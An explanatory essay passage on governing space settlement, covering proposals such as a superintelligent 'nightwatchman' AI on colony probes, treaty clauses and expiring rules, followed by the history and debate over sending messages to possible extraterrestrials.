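The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects space settlement to increase the risks of war and tyranny, and reportedly regards even a self-sufficient colony on Mars as a point of no return. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that federal institutions could reduce these risks. Federations might work within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours. A colony around another star would have to follow most of the rules without waiting for instructions, because messages would take years to arrive.

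Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, building weapons that could destroy the universe, or causing suffering on a vast scale, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. It would also block any departing probe that did not carry a copy of it. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts with colonies around other stars, so they could trade without waiting millions of years to find out whether someone had cheated.

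The plan would replace one irreversible step with another. People might never be able to fix bad rules, but making the rules easy to change could let somebody remove the protections. A flaw shared by every copy could endanger every colony. Using many different designs would avoid that but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules.

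A much simpler start would be a clause in new space treaties making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests. According to the paper, such a clause might meet little resistance now because governments consider rapid expansion into space so unlikely. As with mirror bacteria, it is easier for governments to make a commitment before anyone has an industry to protect.

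The essay also recommends rules that expire unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date would make a permanent ban less likely, but someone could leave during a single lapse. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that governments are unlikely to agree on serious delays, given the commercial and military rewards of space, and that settling questions about property and weapons in advance is more promising.

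### Messages already on their way

People have been sending deliberate messages to possible extraterrestrials for decades. The astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues aimed the 1974 Arecibo message at a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, mainly to show what the telescope could do. Later senders chose nearer targets. Between 1999 and 2008 the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radar in Crimea to send several messages, including one to a star 20 light-years away. NASA beamed a Beatles song toward the North Star in 2008, and a snack company paid to transmit an advertisement the same year. In 2017 the group METI International sent a message to a star 12 light-years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s.

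No binding international rule deals specifically with these messages. Astronomers who search for alien signals have had a voluntary declaration of principles since 1989, revised in 2010. It asks anyone who detects a signal not to reply before international consultation, but it doesn't cover messages sent when no signal has been detected. In 2015 a group that included the writer David Brin and Elon Musk called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages.

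Opponents of sending messages to other stars say that a few people should not take this risk for everybody, since any listeners might be hostile and far more advanced than humans. Supporters reply that such listeners could probably detect Earth already, from its radar signals or the oxygen in its air. They add that if every civilization only listened, none would hear from another. Opponents answer that ordinary radio leakage is much weaker than a message aimed at a star, but astronomers also send powerful radar beams into space when they study asteroids.

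Both sides are guessing about beings that may not exist. The lack of detected signals could mean that nobody is there, nobody is sending, or others have a reason to hide. Sending a message is one way to find out, but the two sides disagree about whether to send one. An answer could also take a very long time, as the earliest possible reply to the Arecibo message would arrive in about 50,000 years.
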